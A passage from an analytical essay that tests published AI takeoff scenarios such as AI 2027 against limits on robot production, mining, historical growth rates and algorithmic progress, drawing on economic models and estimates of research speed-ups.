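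The result is very different if we count other machines. Makers produced about 667,000 humanoids, quadrupeds and robotic arms in 2025, and reaching 12 million takes only 4.2 doublings, or one every ten months. If we also count drones and robot vacuum cleaners, the world already makes about 50 million robots a year, four times the story's figure. The notes to the slowdown ending support a broad definition, and a million machines of all kinds a month by the end of 2028 might be possible if car makers convert their plants quickly. If one in ten were humanoids, the humanoids would need 2.4 times today's supply of reducers. Humanoid output would still have to grow sixfold in a year.

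The next 14 months of the race ending are harder to defend. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled all the economic zones and large parts of the ocean. The zones could have made at most about 6 million robots by the end of 2028 if output rose steadily over the year. If robots cover a tenth of the ocean at one per hectare, there must be 3.6 billion of them. That is 600 times as many, so their number has to double every six or seven weeks. At the fastest learning rate that Forethought considers likely, a robot economy that starts with a doubling time of one year would manage only one or two doublings in 14 months. The story therefore works only if trade with the human economy has already cut the doubling time to about six months and learning is very fast after that.

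### AI managers and robot workers

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. In *AI 2027*, AI systems instead tell each worker by video call which part to install where, and track every supplier's deliveries. This would help if factory projects lose most of their time to poor coordination. There is some evidence that they do, since companies build in 6 to 9 months in China what takes over two years in the West. But if Ford's conversion went five times faster, it would take about two months, and the new machines would have to be made, delivered and calibrated in that time. Better management can't do much if one of those machines takes three months to make, so the machine makers would have to speed up by about as much as the car plants.

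Denain and Rivière also leave out robots that build other robots, which they think would shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. Robots wouldn't save much labour in final assembly. Denain and Rivière estimate that plants making 10 million humanoids a year need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. That may be too low, since RoboFab is due to have 500 staff in 70,000 square feet, and with as many workers per square foot the plants would need nearly 800,000. Either way, far more people work on the parts, materials and machines. If a robot costs $100,000 and about half of that is wages, making 10 million a year takes $500 billion in wages, enough to pay 12.5 million workers $40,000 each.

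If one robot does the work of six people, as Forethought assumes, 2 million robots could do the work of about 12 million people. On the clearly achievable path, manufacturers would have made at most 2 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030, so robot labour would start to matter a lot just as Denain and Rivière's forecast ends. It is therefore reasonable for them to ignore it until then, but their study isn't evidence against fast growth in the 2030s. That growth would require robots that can run machine shops, mines and chemical plants as well as assemble parts. If each robot does the work of only one person, manufacturers would need to make over 12 million to have the same effect.

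How fast robots multiply also depends on how long they last. The two doubling-time calculations above don't subtract robots that break. If the number of robots would double every year without breakdowns, but robots last two years on average, the number doubles about every three and a half years. If they last only one year on average, the number shrinks.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI research group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon the remaining problems with robots will be solved. Cotra thinks software holds robots back more than their bodies do. Lee thinks current robot hands are too clumsy and repairs will cost too much. He gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. He adds that Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels,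 worked well six years ago and still aren't everywhere.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. If manufacturers made 200,000 robots in the first year and doubled output every year, they would reach a total of 100 million in about nine years and a billion in a little over twelve. So his forecast roughly fits Forethought's starting speed of one doubling a year. He disagrees with Forethought mainly about when a good enough prototype will exist and whether growth will speed up afterwards.

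### Mines

Robots also need metal, and new mines are slow to open. One critic of Forethought's paper estimated that going from exploration to a feasibility study takes over a decade, followed by 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction. Forethought's researchers reply that a three-year construction time doesn't force robots to double only every three years, because companies can build many mines in parallel. Mining capacity could then rise eightfold every three years, which would keep pace with robots doubling every year.

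The arithmetic is right, but the builders have to start early. They would always have seven times the existing mining capacity under construction, and would spend about 3.4 times as much each year as they would if mines opened instantly. That is affordable if mines are a small part of total investment, as Forethought's researchers say. But somebody has to pay for mines sized for eight times current demand and trust that the robots will arrive. If planning and permits add 1.8 years to the 2.6 years of construction, the mines have to be sized for 21 times current demand. If builders also have to find the deposits, the total is over 14 years, and they have to plan for more than 16,000 times current demand. So the reply works only if the deposits are already known, or if AI makes exploration and permits much faster.

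None of this affects the first million robots a month. Even if each one weighed two tons, like a car, they would need no more material than US car plants use now, and converting those plants would free some of it. Four doublings later, production would need 16 times as much. At one doubling a year, that would take four years, so if new mines take three years to build, work on them would have to start within a year of reaching the first million a month.

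## Has any economy grown as fast as the scenarios imply?

If robots doubled every year for long enough, the whole economy would eventually grow about as fast. Aschenbrenner expects this to follow superintelligence. In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of Situational Awareness, he writes that growth could reach 30% a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Two doublings a year would be 300% growth. He expects measured GDP to lag behind industry, because regulations may keep doctors and lawyers human and people may still want human nannies.

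*AI 2027* gives a growth rate for one part of the economy, the special economic zones, which would double in about a year. The effect on world growth depends on the zones' size. If they start with 1% of world output and keep doubling every year while the rest of the world grows 3% a year, world growth is 4% in the first year and first passes 30% in the seventh.

"AI 2040" makes the largest claim about the whole economy. In its scenario, annual growth is 50–85% around 2032, with a ceiling of one doubling a year, and world GDP rises 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year. The AI Futures Project says GDP would rise even more if governments didn't strictly limit robot production and AI progress.

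These figures are only just consistent. A 200-fold rise is 7.6 doublings, and the ceiling allows ten in a decade. If growth is 10% in 2030, 25% in 2031 and 50% in 2032, the economy has doubled about once by the end of 2032. To reach the 200-fold rise, it then has to grow by an average of 92% a year for seven years.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, after superintelligence | 30% or more | 2.6 years or less |
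| "AI 2040", 2032 | 50–85% | 1.1–1.7 years |
| "AI 2040", average for the 2030s | 70% | 1.3 years |
| "AI 2027", special economic zones only | about 100% | 1 year |

### The fastest growth on record

According to official statistics, the US economy grew by about 18% in 1941, 19% in 1942 and 17% in 1943. No other three years in the modern US record come close. The country started with about 15% of its workers unemployed and many factories half idle, so it could raise output faster than it built new plants. Growth slowed to 8% in 1944, and output fell by more than a tenth in 1946.

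Poorer countries have kept up fast growth for much longer. China averaged about 10% a year for the three decades after 1980, and about a dozen economies since 1950 have managed 7% for 25 years. They grew this fast partly by buying machines and copying methods that richer countries had already developed, and by moving farm workers into factories. Countries at the technological frontier have no more advanced economy to copy. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that rich countries already have so much capital that they grow mainly by getting more output from the same capital and labour. The US has grown by about 3% a year since 1950, or 2% per person.

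The highest rates come from small countries that found oil. Equatorial Guinea's economy grew by about 150% in 1997. Guyana, with roughly 800,000 people, started pumping oil at the end of 2019 and grew by about 40% a year from 2020 to 2024. That growth depended on foreign companies' money and equipment, and on sales to a world economy thousands of times Guyana's size. The zones in "AI 2027" can also buy from the ordinary economy at first, but the world as a whole has no outside supplier.

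An economy can also grow very fast while recovering from a collapse. Libya's economy shrank by at least half during the civil war of 2011 and then grew by more than 80% in 2012, which still left it smaller than before the war. The oil wells and pipelines already existed, and workers only had to restart them.

None of these cases is a precedent for the scenarios. No large economy has grown 20% in a single year without first losing output, and no frontier economy has sustained even 10% a year for a decade.

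### What 30% growth requires

To grow, an economy has to replace the capital that wears out and add more. If each dollar of yearly output needs a fixed amount of capital, the share of output that goes into investment is

investment share = (growth rate + depreciation rate) × capital per dollar of output

US buildings, roads and machines are worth roughly three times a year's GDP, and about 5% of their value wears out each year. Keeping that ratio while growing 2% a year takes investment of (0.02 + 0.05) × 3, or 21% of GDP, which is about what the US invests. China invests over 40%, which by the same formula supports growth of about 9%, close to its actual record.

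Growth of 30% a year is 26.2% when compounded continuously, which is the rate to use in the formula because new machines start producing before the year is over. Investment would then take (0.262 + 0.05) × 3, or 94% of GDP, leaving people 6% of output to live on, compared with about 80% today.

| Growth per year | $3 of capital per $1 of output | $1.50 | $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21% | 10% | 7% |
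| 10% | 44% | 22% | 15% |
| 30% | 94% | 47% | 31% |
| 70% | 174% | 87% | 58% |
| 100% | 223% | 111% | 74% |

Today's economy couldn't sustain the growth in "AI 2040" even if everybody stopped consuming. A scenario with growth of 30% or more has to assume much more output from each dollar of capital, for example from running factories day and night. Running them longer would help little today because the extra shifts need workers.

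Every necessary input also has to keep up with output, or the slowest-growing one limits growth. Electricity supply, for example, has to grow as fast as output unless producers learn to use less electricity per unit of output.

Measured GDP growth also depends on how spending is divided. Suppose manufactured goods are half of all spending and their output doubles in a year, while human services grow 2%. GDP then grows by about 51%. But if goods become so cheap that they make up only a tenth of spending, the same doubling adds 10 percentage points and GDP grows about 12%. An industrial explosion could therefore happen without GDP ever growing 70% a year.

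### Binder's input-output estimate

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (Binder, 2026) avoids the problem of prices by estimating physical output instead of GDP. It uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables for 398 industries, which record what each industry buys from every other, along with data on the equipment and buildings each industry uses.

He writes the output of all the industries as a list, x. Three tables, A, D and K, then give what each industry needs per dollar of output: materials and services (A), replacements for worn-out capital (D), and the capital itself (K). If nobody consumes anything, all output goes to these three uses:

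x = Ax + Dx + gKx

The largest g that solves this equation with positive output in every industry is the fastest rate at which the economy can keep growing. John von Neumann worked out the theory in the 1930s. Only one mix of industries can sustain the maximum rate, and it has far more machinery and metal production than the US has now.

Binder leaves labour out of the equation because he assumes that AI can do every job, but he includes the cost of replacing workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, and a $425,000 share of a data centre provides the thinking for 130. At those prices, robots and chips are a small part of the economy's capital. Even if both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years with factories running at today's hours.

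His main estimates assume higher factory use, either at the output manufacturers could reach in a national emergency or with every plant running 168 hours a week.

| Assumptions | Emergency output | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested, with building delays and mining twice as capital-intensive | 80% a year (doubles in 1.2 years) | 159% a year (9 months) |
| The same, with a large share consumed | 38% a year (2.2 years) | 77% a year (1.2 years) |

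Under the simple formula, Binder's 80% growth means the economy needs only about $1.50 of capital per dollar of output, half today's figure. That is plausible, because machine shops need less capital than houses and the machines work longer hours. Even the least favourable case in the table exceeds Aschenbrenner's 30%. The 70% average in "AI 2040" would need either nearly round-the-clock production or less consumption.

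The result doesn't depend much on the choice of country. Binder repeats the calculation with coarser data for 18 OECD members and finds similar rates, after excluding Ireland and the UK because of problems with their figures. The result depends more on how machines wear out. Binder assumes that a machine loses the same value each year however much it is used. If wear rises with use, growth falls by about 2.5 percentage points at emergency output and 9 points at 168 hours a week.

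Binder also assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, which makes his estimate conservative in one respect. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* argues that companies would redesign production once labour was nearly free, for instance by leaving out equipment and buildings that only human workers need. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the wider economic literature and also find that fully automating production has a dramatic effect on growth, even if research isn't automated.

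### Objections to the estimate

The 80% rate assumes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* considers how today's economy could get there if investors diverted part of its output into factories staffed by robots. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. In the scenario, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two, or 19% a year and then 41%. Growth in the first four years is therefore no faster than in the US war economy at its peak, although it lasts longer.

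This makes the scenarios' dates harder to meet than their growth rates. If electricity use grows in proportion to output, 50% growth in 2032 would require the robot build-out to begin by about 2026. "AI 2040" requires either a much faster transition than Binder's or an economy that uses much less electricity per dollar of output.

**Building times.** Binder assumes delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Because builders commit materials gradually, a six-month delay corresponds to about a year of construction. A new chip plant takes four to five years to build. In an economy growing 80% a year, a plant that takes four and a half years has to be sized for 14 times the demand when work starts. One commenter on Binder's post thought this could make chips the bottleneck. Binder replied that chip plants are a small part of total capital, so the economy can afford to build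 far more of them than it needs at first. He is probably right about the cost, but he said he hadn't investigated chip production in detail, and his tables group it with other industries, which could hide a bottleneck.

People still use nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes. Doubling the world's capital stock with today's methods would take another 800 million tonnes, or 35 years of current production. Builders could replace much of it with aluminium, which is far more abundant and conducts 61% as well as copper of the same thickness. Binder estimates that copper mines would need twice as much capital per tonne in an economy five times larger, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times larger. Beyond that, the ore may be so poor that extraction takes at least 100 times the energy. Because mining is only about 1% of output, the higher cost has little effect on overall growth.

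Oil runs short sooner, because building the capital for an economy four times larger would use up most of what remains. Binder thinks switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs. A commenter pointed out that the four hours of battery storage in Binder's solar estimate would not provide reliable power, and Binder agreed. The renewable version of his economy would therefore probably grow more slowly than he first calculated, unless batteries get much cheaper.

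The capital tables cover equipment and structures but not land, so the estimate treats land as free. This matters little at first, because if industry covers 0.1% of a country and output per hectare stays the same, output can double ten times before industry covers the whole country. Land limits how long the growth can last, and it might slow growth earlier if owners refuse to sell or local governments refuse permits.

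Another commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder replied that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That leaves room for at least three doublings before people run out of things to want. But many of those people would have lost their wages to robots, so they could buy the goods only if governments or owners shared the income. Otherwise, the buyers would have to be the owners and governments, who might want weapons or more factories. That would still be growth in Binder's sense, though most people would be no better off.

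Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, because any country that allowed robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. If production doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as the others. Forethought's introduction to an interview with him lists annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation" among the topics. The input-output tables can't settle the objection about regulation. Governments have often accepted lower growth to protect workers or residents, and in "AI 2040" the US and China agree to limit robots because they expect such growth. Whether an agreement like that would last is a political question.

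If AI could do all but one task in 20, everyone could move to the remaining tasks, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. Binder's reasoning is sound as long as people can retrain and move. If the remaining tasks needed rare skills, such as repairing lithography machines, labour would run short much sooner.

### Economists and AI researchers

Most economists expect far slower growth than the scenarios imply. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of published estimates, includes one of the more optimistic, by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in 2023. They suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, for a gain of 18% over ten years. They also add one percentage point to long-run growth. Output then nearly doubles in 20 years, growing about 3.5% a year.

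Binder complains that economists reach low growth forecasts by denying that AI will be able to do human work, but a survey suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists about a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which robots do housework better than people and perform every task in autonomous factories. They gave it an average probability of 14%, but even if it happened, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% without assuming the scenario.

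Binder calculates that a robot would pay for itself in six weeks, which should attract far more investment than 3.5% growth implies. The economists may have expected robots to stay expensive or companies to adopt them slowly, or they may have anchored on past technology booms. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* gets a larger effect from a growth model, in which an economy with autonomous AI agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average than one that uses AI only as a tool, and 2.6 points faster in the median run.

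On an Epoch AI podcast, the organisation's director Jaime Sevilla and head of data Yafah Edelman settled on about 10% growth by the mid-2030s, which they joked economists would call insanely high and AI people insanely low. Their estimate assumes that AI can do all cognitive work but that there are few robots. They put tasks that people can do entirely remotely at about 30% of US working time, and suggest as a rule of thumb that automating 1% of tasks in a year adds one point to that year's growth. Raising growth from 2% to 10% would then require automating 8% of tasks a year, so the remote tasks would run out in less than four years. After that, growth would slow again unless robots were ready.

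They define explosive growth as at least 30% a year for five years or more, and think it would follow if AI could do every job. They also mention that Epoch AI's models often give much higher figures. In one of these models, *GATE* (2025), investment buys computing power, which automates a growing share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model includes costs for expanding capital quickly and lets users add a resource in fixed supply, such as land.

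GATE assumes that an imaginary planner chooses the best investment path for society. In the basic version, this planner knows in advance that AI will pay off. Edelman calls this her biggest disagreement with the model, because real investors spend some multiple of the revenue they can already see. The model has an option to make investors uncertain, which slows investment and automation. Leaving out technological progress unrelated to AI makes GATE's results too low, while its simple account of demand could make them too high. The results are more useful for showing which assumptions produce explosive growth than for predicting when it would happen.

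The two groups mostly disagree about whether labour will remain scarce. If AI only makes existing workers more productive, it multiplies their output once, as in the 18% estimate. If factories can build machines that replace workers, a larger economy builds more of them, which makes it larger still. The first assumption rules out 30% growth whatever parameter values a model uses, while the second makes growth as low as 3% hard to get.

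### What a missing precedent proves

The highest growth rates on record are good evidence against fast growth by ordinary means. Wartime planning, very high investment, copying foreign technology and working longer hours have all been tried, and they have never produced growth of 20% a year in a large economy. This record is strong evidence against a scenario in which the US grows 30% a year because AI helps office staff work better.

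The historical record is much weaker evidence against such fast growth in an economy that manufactures its own workers, because every country in the record had to wait about 20 years for each new worker to grow up. The wartime US hit this limit quickly. By 1944 unemployment was just over 1%, and few people were left to hire.

Someone in 1700 who took the fastest sustained growth on record as a maximum would have been badly wrong. Aschenbrenner reproduces the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in different eras: 230,000 years for hunters, 860 for farmers, 58 from about 1730 and 15 from about 1903. Growth of 30% a year would cut the doubling time to 2.6 years, about a sixfold speed-up, which is smaller than the 15-fold speed-up between farming and the era that began about 1730.

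But the table has only three such changes, and the early figures are rough guesses. Somebody who predicted a new era in a randomly chosen century would nearly always have been wrong too. So the table shows that a change of this size is possible but gives very little evidence about when one will happen. A Coefficient Giving report combines the two considerations. It estimates at least a 10% chance that AI causes explosive growth this century, based on a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time and a more than one-in-three chance that such growth follows. It also estimates at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only every 50 years or so.

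Binder's calculation shows that current machinery could reproduce itself fast enough, which is a reason to raise the second of those figures but has no bearing on the first. The lack of a precedent therefore matters most for scenarios where growth comes early. Aschenbrenner's 30% growth in the 2030s is physically possible if robots can do nearly all industrial work by about 2030. The 50–85% growth that "AI 2040" expects around 2032 would need the same robots several years sooner, when Denain and Rivière forecast that manufacturers will have made only a few million humanoids.

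## Can better algorithms make the physical limits irrelevant?

Robots and chip plants take years to build, but an AI company can use a better training method on the chips it already has. AI in a scenario can therefore improve very fast while using only modest amounts of chips and power. Forecasters track this with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. If a new method needs a sixth of the computation to train an equally capable model, 10 GW of data centres can do training that used to take 60 GW.

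Ordinary software progress can also make up for small hardware shortfalls. Suppose the leading company in "AI 2027" needs 15 GW and gets only 10. If its algorithms improve 3x a year, they would make up for the missing third in about four and a half months, though fewer chips would slow its research.

### Research speed in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" relies on much faster software progress than this. The table shows Dean's figures for the leading company in each quarter of 2027, with experiment compute calculated from the two rows above it. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count measures its size. A research speed of 4x means a week of software research with AI help achieves as much as four weeks without it.

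| 2027 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's compute (million H100e) | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Share used for experiments | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Experiment compute (million H100e) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Model size (trillion parameters) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Research speed | 4x | 10x | 50x | 2,000x |

The company's hardware roughly doubles and its experiment compute grows more than fivefold, but research gets 500 times faster. Each chip used for experiments would therefore have to produce about 90 times as much progress as at the start of the year. The best model also shrinks to a fifth of its size while improving from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any human. Dean attributes this to algorithms improving so fast that they approach the limits of intelligence.

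Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to better algorithms. It argues that if AI researchers improved algorithms ten times as fast on the same chips, AI overall would improve about five times as fast. The improved AIs would be better researchers and speed up the next round. This would produce a data centre full of superintelligences in a world that had otherwise barely changed, and they would start building factories and robots only after that.

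Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, calculate how long this would take with no increase in training compute. They estimate how many years human researchers would need for each step without AI help, then how much AI speeds up research at the start and end of the step. If the speed-up rises exponentially from *a* to *b* during a step of *Y* human-only years, the step takes

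time = Y × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

| Step | Human-only years (median) | Speed-up, start to end | Time from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5x to 25x | 0.40 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25x to 250x | 0.30 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 | 250x to 2,000x | 0.16 years |

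The formula reproduces their simulated medians for the last two steps. Their median for the first step is 0.3 years, partly because they allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The three steps add up to about ten months, and the story takes nine, from March to December 2027.

The arithmetic is consistent, but the inputs are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range is 2.3 to 380 human-only years for the second step and 2.4 to a million for the third. Dean's table labels 2,000x as the average for the last quarter, which would mean 500 human-only years of research in three months. The three steps need only 118 human-only years in total, so 2,000x is probably the figure for December.

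### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes each year to train a model to a given level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects most of the estimates below. The last two rows are from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers.

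| Measure | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5x |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5x |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3x |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5x |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10x |
| Benchmark scores, most capable models | 6x (range 1–50x) |
| Benchmark scores, models with the best algorithms | 9x (range 3–40x) |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Estimates for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, leave out gains from later stages such as training models to reason. Progress may also be faster for large models than for small ones, in which case no single rate applies to both.

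Ho and colleagues' range is wide for another reason. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where *k* is how much capability extra computation adds and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used the same training recipe. The first two generations gave 0.18 and 0.20, and the third gave 0.12. A lower *k* means that computation helps less, so algorithms must account for more of the progress. The estimated gain was 5x and 4x a year with the first two values and 20x with the third. Ho and colleagues doubt the third value but had no strong reason to drop it, so their 6x comes from the average.

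All these figures measure how much better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that a scenario should instead use how much more computation old algorithms would need to match new ones, which could be far larger. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the top chess programs. They may be right, but nobody can measure the gain at a level of capability that no model has reached.

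### Subtracting the hardware

A reader can test a scenario's claim about software by subtracting the growth in capability that extra hardware explains, then checking whether anyone has observed software progress fast enough to account for the remaining growth.

The best models have recently improved by 0.55 units a year on the scale used by Ho and colleagues. Training compute grew about 4.2x a year according to EPRI, which explains 0.24 of those units (*k* × ln(4.2), with *k* = 0.168). The remaining 0.31 units correspond to a software gain of about 6x a year. This doesn't independently confirm their 6x estimate, because it uses the same scale and the same *k*.

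In "AI 2027", the computation used to train the company's best model only doubles between March and December 2027, which adds 0.12 units. "AI 2027" doesn't place its AIs on this scale, so suppose the jump from superhuman coder to superintelligence is only as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which was 1.05 units. Algorithms then have to supply the other 0.93 units in nine months, which means cutting the computation needed 260-fold. At 6x a year, they would cut it about fourfold in that time.

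The figure of 260 depends heavily on *k*, ranging from about 95 to 3,200 across the three Llama values. The gap varies less when expressed as years of software progress at the recent pace, which gives 2.4 to 3.5 years, with 3.1 as the central figure. Fitting 3.1 years of progress into nine months means improving software about four times as fast as companies have recently managed. If the jump is twice as large, software has to improve nine times as fast.

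Ho and colleagues found one past acceleration. Around April 2024, several months before reasoning models became common, capability growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The smaller jump would need about 1.4 units a year, another doubling, which doesn't seem out of reach. But Kokotajlo and Lifland think the jump needs 118 human-only years of research, so research would have to average about 160 times the human-only pace for nine months, and nothing in the record is close to that.

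### Where the speed-ups come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder writes code about 100 times faster than the company's programmers. They expect this to speed up research only fivefold, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The gain comes from concentrating chips on the most valuable project, running smaller experiments and catching bugs before they waste computing time.

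Kokotajlo and Lifland's 25x estimate for a superhuman researcher depends on small surveys. They asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on compute. A researcher who works 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work, so they estimate a speed-up of 7x instead of 30x. Extending the original 60% at a constant rate would give about 14x, which would raise the final 25x to roughly 50x. The lowest answer, 20%, would give about 3x and reduce the final figure to roughly 10x.

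The last two speed-ups go beyond anything people have experienced. They start from a survey of eight current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, whose median answer implied that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone chose experiments as well as its best researcher instead of its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best human, which gives another tenfold speed-up. Their final factor of eight is a rough guess. They see no sign that the best human researchers are close to a limit, which is a reason to expect some further gain but not one this large.

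Lifland has since become more cautious about the timing. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he says the original model for when AI would automate coding wrongly assumed that AI which doubles researchers' productivity also doubles the rate of software progress. The easiest discoveries come first, so the same productivity achieves less as algorithms get better.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the project's revised model, predicts full coding automation about three to five years later than before, mostly because of changes like this one. In some of its simulations, superintelligence follows within months, while in others progress slows and the company needs more compute to get there. With the settings chosen by Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year is 26%, which he raises to 30% after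 considering what the model leaves out. He therefore considers the fast path in "AI 2027" less likely than not.

### Experiments still need chips

Researchers can't tell which new algorithms work without testing them, and the tests need chips. Lifland estimates that even unlimited coding labour would speed up a company's research only about 15-fold, because the company would still have the same compute and the same judgement about what to test. His revised model therefore gives a lot of weight to research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. If a company's taste improves fivefold, it can learn as much from one chip as it used to learn from five.

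Replies to the compute objection mostly rely on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments. Some critics argue that if 10% of research work can't be automated, research can speed up at most tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that a company could make the other 90% more valuable by choosing better experiments, even if none of them ran faster. That is correct, but the argument then depends entirely on how much AI's research taste improves, and Lifland says the speed of that improvement has essentially not been studied in public.

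Experiments may also already use more compute than "AI 2027" assumes. Dean gives them 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions differ, because the 90% includes every training run that didn't directly produce a released model, and Dean would count some of these in the 40% for training. But if most of the compute already goes to trial runs, the company has less to move into experiments in 2027. More than half of the fivefold growth in Dean's experiment compute comes from raising experiments' share from 14% to 35%.

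### Is research already accelerating itself?

Whether AI progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next one. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three terms that has to exceed one:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms

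The return to research is the exponential growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. If effort grows 3x a year, roughly in line with the growth in staff and chips, the return is 1.0 when algorithms improve 3x a year and 2.1 when they improve 10x. The disagreement over algorithmic progress therefore changes one of the three terms by about a factor of two.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the product exceeds one if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of the scale above, raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from AI engineers' reports that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point makes research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15%. They conclude that progress isn't yet accelerating on its own, but that the effect has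 been getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

The 9% is a weak figure because it rests on what engineers say about their own work. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025 that AI had begun to speed up their research, but the size of the effect was unclear. It is also getting harder to measure the effect well. AXRP's host, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, says METR struggles to measure the speed-up because hardly anyone is willing to work without AI for comparison.

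Research could also accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part needed no computation, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so it might become very good at optimising algorithms without improving as fast at other work. A scenario therefore can't assume that faster AI research leads directly to faster economic growth.

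### Efficiency doesn't cut the power bill

So far, companies have used better algorithms to do more with AI rather than to cut power use. The stock of AI chips has grown 3.3x a year even while algorithms improved several-fold a year. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. A scenario that uses better algorithms to reduce its power figures would therefore depart from this trend.

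Dean's forecast also has the share of the leading company's compute that serves customers falling, from 33% in 2024 to 13% at the end of 2027, while the amount rises from about 75,000 H100e to 2 million. The company doubles its total hardware in the same year that its best model becomes five times smaller. Anyone proposing a scenario with fast software progress and falling power demand would have to explain why a company would stop buying chips just after they had become far more valuable.

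### When the escape is legitimate

A scenario can fairly answer a hardware objection with better algorithms if it states the software gain separately and the gain is close to what researchers have measured. Gains of 3x to 10x a year can make up for a late data centre or a shortage of memory chips. A scenario that assumes faster gains needs evidence for them, including where the compute for the experiments comes from. "AI 2027" openly states its speed-ups, reasoning and ranges, and describes its forecast as relying substantially on intuition. Small surveys give some support to its 25x speed-up for a superhuman researcher, but the 5x for a superhuman coder is its own rough estimate, and the 250x and 2,000x are conjectures.

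Appealing to better algorithms makes a scenario untestable when the assumed software gain is whatever progress the hardware doesn't explain. One way to check is to halve the scenario's chips and see whether any date changes. If none does, the chip figures don't affect the scenario, and auditing them can't support or undermine it.

A software explosion should be visible once it begins, as long as new models' benchmark scores are still published. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method, which relies on those scores, usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of the runs without a doubling. Astral Codex Ten expects companies to release few new models during an explosion because they would rather use the chips for research. Outsiders would then need the figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish: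 how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

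## How have published scenarios scored when their numbers were checked?

Some forecasts in Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness and the AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" can now be compared with what happened. An outside auditor checked Situational Awareness in June 2025, a year after it came out, and concluded that its estimates mostly held up. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Both results depend heavily on the graders' counting methods.

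### Situational Awareness after one year

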